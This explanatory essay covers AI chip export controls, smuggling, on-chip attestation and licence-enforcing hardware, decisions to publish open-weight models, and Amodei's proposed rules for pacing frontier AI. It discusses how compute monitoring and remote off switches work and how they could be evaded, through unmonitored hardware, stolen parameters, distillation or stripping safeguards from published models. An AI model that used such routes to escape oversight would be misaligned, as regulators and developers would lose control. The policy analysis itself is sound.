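Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. Under the October 2023 rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled, and lower limits apply to chips designed for data centres.

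The neural processor in a Copilot+ PC must perform at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of at least 320. Phone chips are in the same range, while an H100 scores nearly 16,000. Most gaming cards also fall below the limit, but the fastest exceed it, and Nvidia had to make slower versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 for China. The controls therefore cover the most powerful home computers. Extending them to phones would mean requiring export licences for one of the world's most widely traded products to restrict chips that are useless for frontier training.

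US export rules for data-centre chips have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system that limited how much computing power each country could buy, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Gomes recounts that in August 2025 the government let Nvidia and AMD sell weaker AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China its stronger H200 chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The controls still covered the strongest chips in 2026, but allowed more exports than two years earlier.

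Smuggling weakens the controls further. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Ball wrote in April 2025 that the agency responsible for the controls lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems.

Ball thinks the controls have worked reasonably well but doubts that they can stop China from training some frontier models. He says supporters of the controls mainly want to deny China the benefits of using AI throughout its economy, which takes far more chips than training a few models. On-device AI slightly undermines that aim. A country with too few data-centre chips can still give people translation, dictation and simple answers on their phones, though it would struggle to run millions of agents.

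Chip controls also do not restrict the use of a model that has already been downloaded. The system proposed in January 2025 would have restricted exports of the parameters of the strongest closed models, but it exempted published ones. For owners of personal devices, the controls matter mainly because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Fewer chips may slow those developers down, or push them to make their models more efficient, which would make the models easier to run on a phone. Gomes takes DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that controls cannot prevent capable models. R1 supports that claim, but it does not show what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

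Ball expects China to develop its own advanced chip industry eventually, partly because of American limits on chips. Those limits would then lose most of their effect.

### Chips that report on themselves

Some researchers want chips to prove how their owners use them. In attestation, a protected part of the chip signs a statement about what the chip is or what it has run, and a regulator checks the signature. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that slow down or stop unless their licence is renewed periodically. They also consider limiting how many chips can exchange data at full speed, which would prevent large clusters without affecting a gamer who owns one card. Their most drastic idea is to require several parties to approve a training run before it can start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person's authorisation. They describe all of this as speculative.

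Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees such chips as an alternative to restricting open-weight models. He favours a design called FlexHEG, which puts a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to check that its use follows agreed rules. He proposes three rules to begin with:

- The chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
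- A model above a higher threshold can run only on registered hardware, so that nobody can make extra copies.
- The chips report regularly that they are complying. If a report is late, the chip loses some of its abilities but does not shut down.

A chip without an internet connection could check its licence locally and renew it later. Existing chips would have no processor for this, or only a partial version, so coverage would grow as owners replaced them. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, which also took years.

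His rules would do little about models people run at home. Modifying a small model on a gaming PC takes far less computation than the first rule would record, and a phone model is too small for the second to cover. The second rule also conflicts with the paper's defence of openness, because a developer cannot let anyone download a model and also confine it to registered hardware. The scheme looks more suitable for frontier models that stay in data centres, but even there the technology is immature. Gomes reports that most sealed processing still runs on main processors, although graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast in one set of tests.

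Ball sees an advantage in on-chip monitoring because it would relieve developers of open-weight models of a duty they cannot perform. But he objects that it would create a security weakness and could let the government watch everything people do with AI on those chips. He expects some users to turn to an underground market for unmonitored hardware and other countries to try harder to make their own chips. Gomes acknowledges similar dangers and cites Heim's warning that even allies may avoid chips that another government can switch off. Under Gomes's proposal, several parties would have to approve any restriction, each restriction would be publicly recorded, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them.

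The seriousness of these objections depends on what the chip does. A chip that examines people's requests is a surveillance tool whatever the safeguards, whereas one that only counts operations and reports the total for a large cluster reveals little about anybody. The security objection applies mostly to the remote off switch, because an attacker who controlled it could disable many data centres at once. Governments could therefore learn a good deal about large training runs from chips that keep records and have no off switch. Putting the same chips in personal devices would expose far more people and reveal almost nothing about frontier training.

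### The decision to publish

A developer can test a model, delay it, limit who uses it or decide never to release it, but only until it publishes the parameters. Others can then use the model without paying to train it. Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment, another expensive step that inspectors can monitor. But they note that someone who has a model's parameters doesn't need to train it, whereas someone who has a nuclear weapon design still needs the enriched uranium.

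People can remove the safeguards built into a published model, so before publishing, the developer has to judge what the model could do without them. The developer also has to allow for better tools that others may later build around the model, because it cannot be recalled once published. These risks justify a stricter test for publication than for release on a server, where the operator can add a filter later.

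There are also strong arguments for publishing models. Gomes cites research that found the large cloud companies have public data centres in only 39 countries and offer AI chips in 30 of them. Other countries can use foreign services or run published models, and only the second option lets them adapt a model to their own language and laws without sending data abroad. Gomes also argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies and to providers the rules don't cover. Ball judged in April 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk, but warned that this could change.

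That extra risk depends on what is already available. Blocking a model achieves little if an equally capable one is on the internet, as the government's order against Fable illustrated. The first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability has no equivalent, so publishing it is the decisive step. A rule that applied only to such models would not affect most open-weight development.

A developer can release a smaller version of a model, give outside researchers supervised access to the full version, or delay publication. Sastry and colleagues suggest that an international laboratory might publish a model's parameters once better models exist and the risks look low enough. By then, the people who defend computer systems would have had stronger tools for some time.

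Closed models can also spread without their developers choosing to release them. A thief who copies the parameters can run the model anywhere or post it online, so protecting them is part of release policy even for companies that never publish their models. To improve this protection, Ball supports giving companies faster building permits for large data centres if they meet strict cybersecurity standards. Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities more slowly through distillation, which trains a student model on the original's outputs. The student will be weaker than the original, but its owner can publish it.

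National rules are also limited because developers of open-weight models work in several countries. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer a model in Europe, and it exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. But a developer in China can still post a model on a website that Europeans can reach. An American law against publishing dangerous models would restrict American companies first, and would need some understanding with China to work well.

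### Using the time before abilities spread

Sastry and colleagues describe compute governance as a way to influence when people get a capability, more than whether they ever get it. They conclude that society should use powerful, governable computers to prepare defences against what people will later do on ungoverned ones. If recent trends continue, there is about a year to prepare before a model running on a gaming card matches the current frontier on exam questions, and about two years before one running on a phone does. Dangerous abilities may take longer to reach these devices, since small models do worse at long tasks.

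Lawmaking is slow by comparison. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the EU published it in 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028. If a government starts writing a law when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability, models on home computers will probably have that ability before the law is finished.

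The best use of the time depends on the threat. Cybersecurity needs the least notice, because defenders can use the frontier model itself and companies can often write a software fix in days. Biosecurity needs more, because checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better detection of outbreaks and the capacity to make vaccines quickly all take years to build. Governments would have to start on these before any model makes them urgent.

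Defenders with data centres will usually have better models than attackers with laptops. This advantage helps against continuing threats such as fraud, where defenders can use the stronger model to keep up with attackers. It helps less against a pathogen, because one successful attack may be enough to cause an epidemic, which a better model cannot undo. For such threats, keeping the ability to assist an attack out of published models is safer than relying on a later defence.

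Governments could also measure how long they have before dangerous abilities reach consumer devices. Official testers already examine frontier models for these abilities, and they could run the same tests every few months on the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card or a phone. The results would be more useful for planning than estimates of the lag based on exam questions.

### Amodei's proposals

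Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the development of frontier AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, he argued that preventing risks needed time to keep up with the abilities of new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) describes them in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. All five apply to frontier companies, so they would affect local models only indirectly.

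| Principle | What companies or governments would do | Likely effect on local models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Early warning of abilities that smaller models may acquire later |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine each model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use | Could keep a dangerous model from being sold or copied |
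| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access much like an employee's | Could reveal weak protection of the parameters |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies might have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one | Slower arrival of new abilities everywhere |
| Pacing the frontier | The law moderates how fast abilities advance across the industry | Slower arrival of new abilities everywhere |

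The power to block a release matters most for personal devices. According to Stanton, Amodei wants the government to be able to stop "commercial model releases" and internal training or use. This wording leaves a gap, because a developer that gives its parameters away might argue that it has made no commercial release. A law should explicitly cover the publication of parameters, because that is the only kind of release a government cannot reverse. Amodei also wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

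*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a country create AI above a specified level. Pacing would delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but it would not necessarily lengthen the time between that appearance and the ability's arrival on home computers. If only the leading developers slow down, developers of smaller models can catch up and the gap will shrink. Defenders would then have longer to prepare before the ability exists, but less time to use the frontier model before attackers have something similar.

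Amodei would address this problem, at least for China, by combining the domestic rules with other measures. He would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres elsewhere, strengthen the protection of model parameters and crack down on distillation. Together these measures would slow the spread of frontier abilities to open-weight models. They would also protect the business of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with cheap Chinese ones. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but the measures could still reduce a real risk.

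It is uncertain whether federal AI regulation will become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate on AI safety.

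Anthropic has adopted some of the measures voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later models' abilities. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its parameters. The delay may matter more than the 14-day wait for the spread of AI to personal devices, because better security makes it less likely that somebody will steal the model and post it online.
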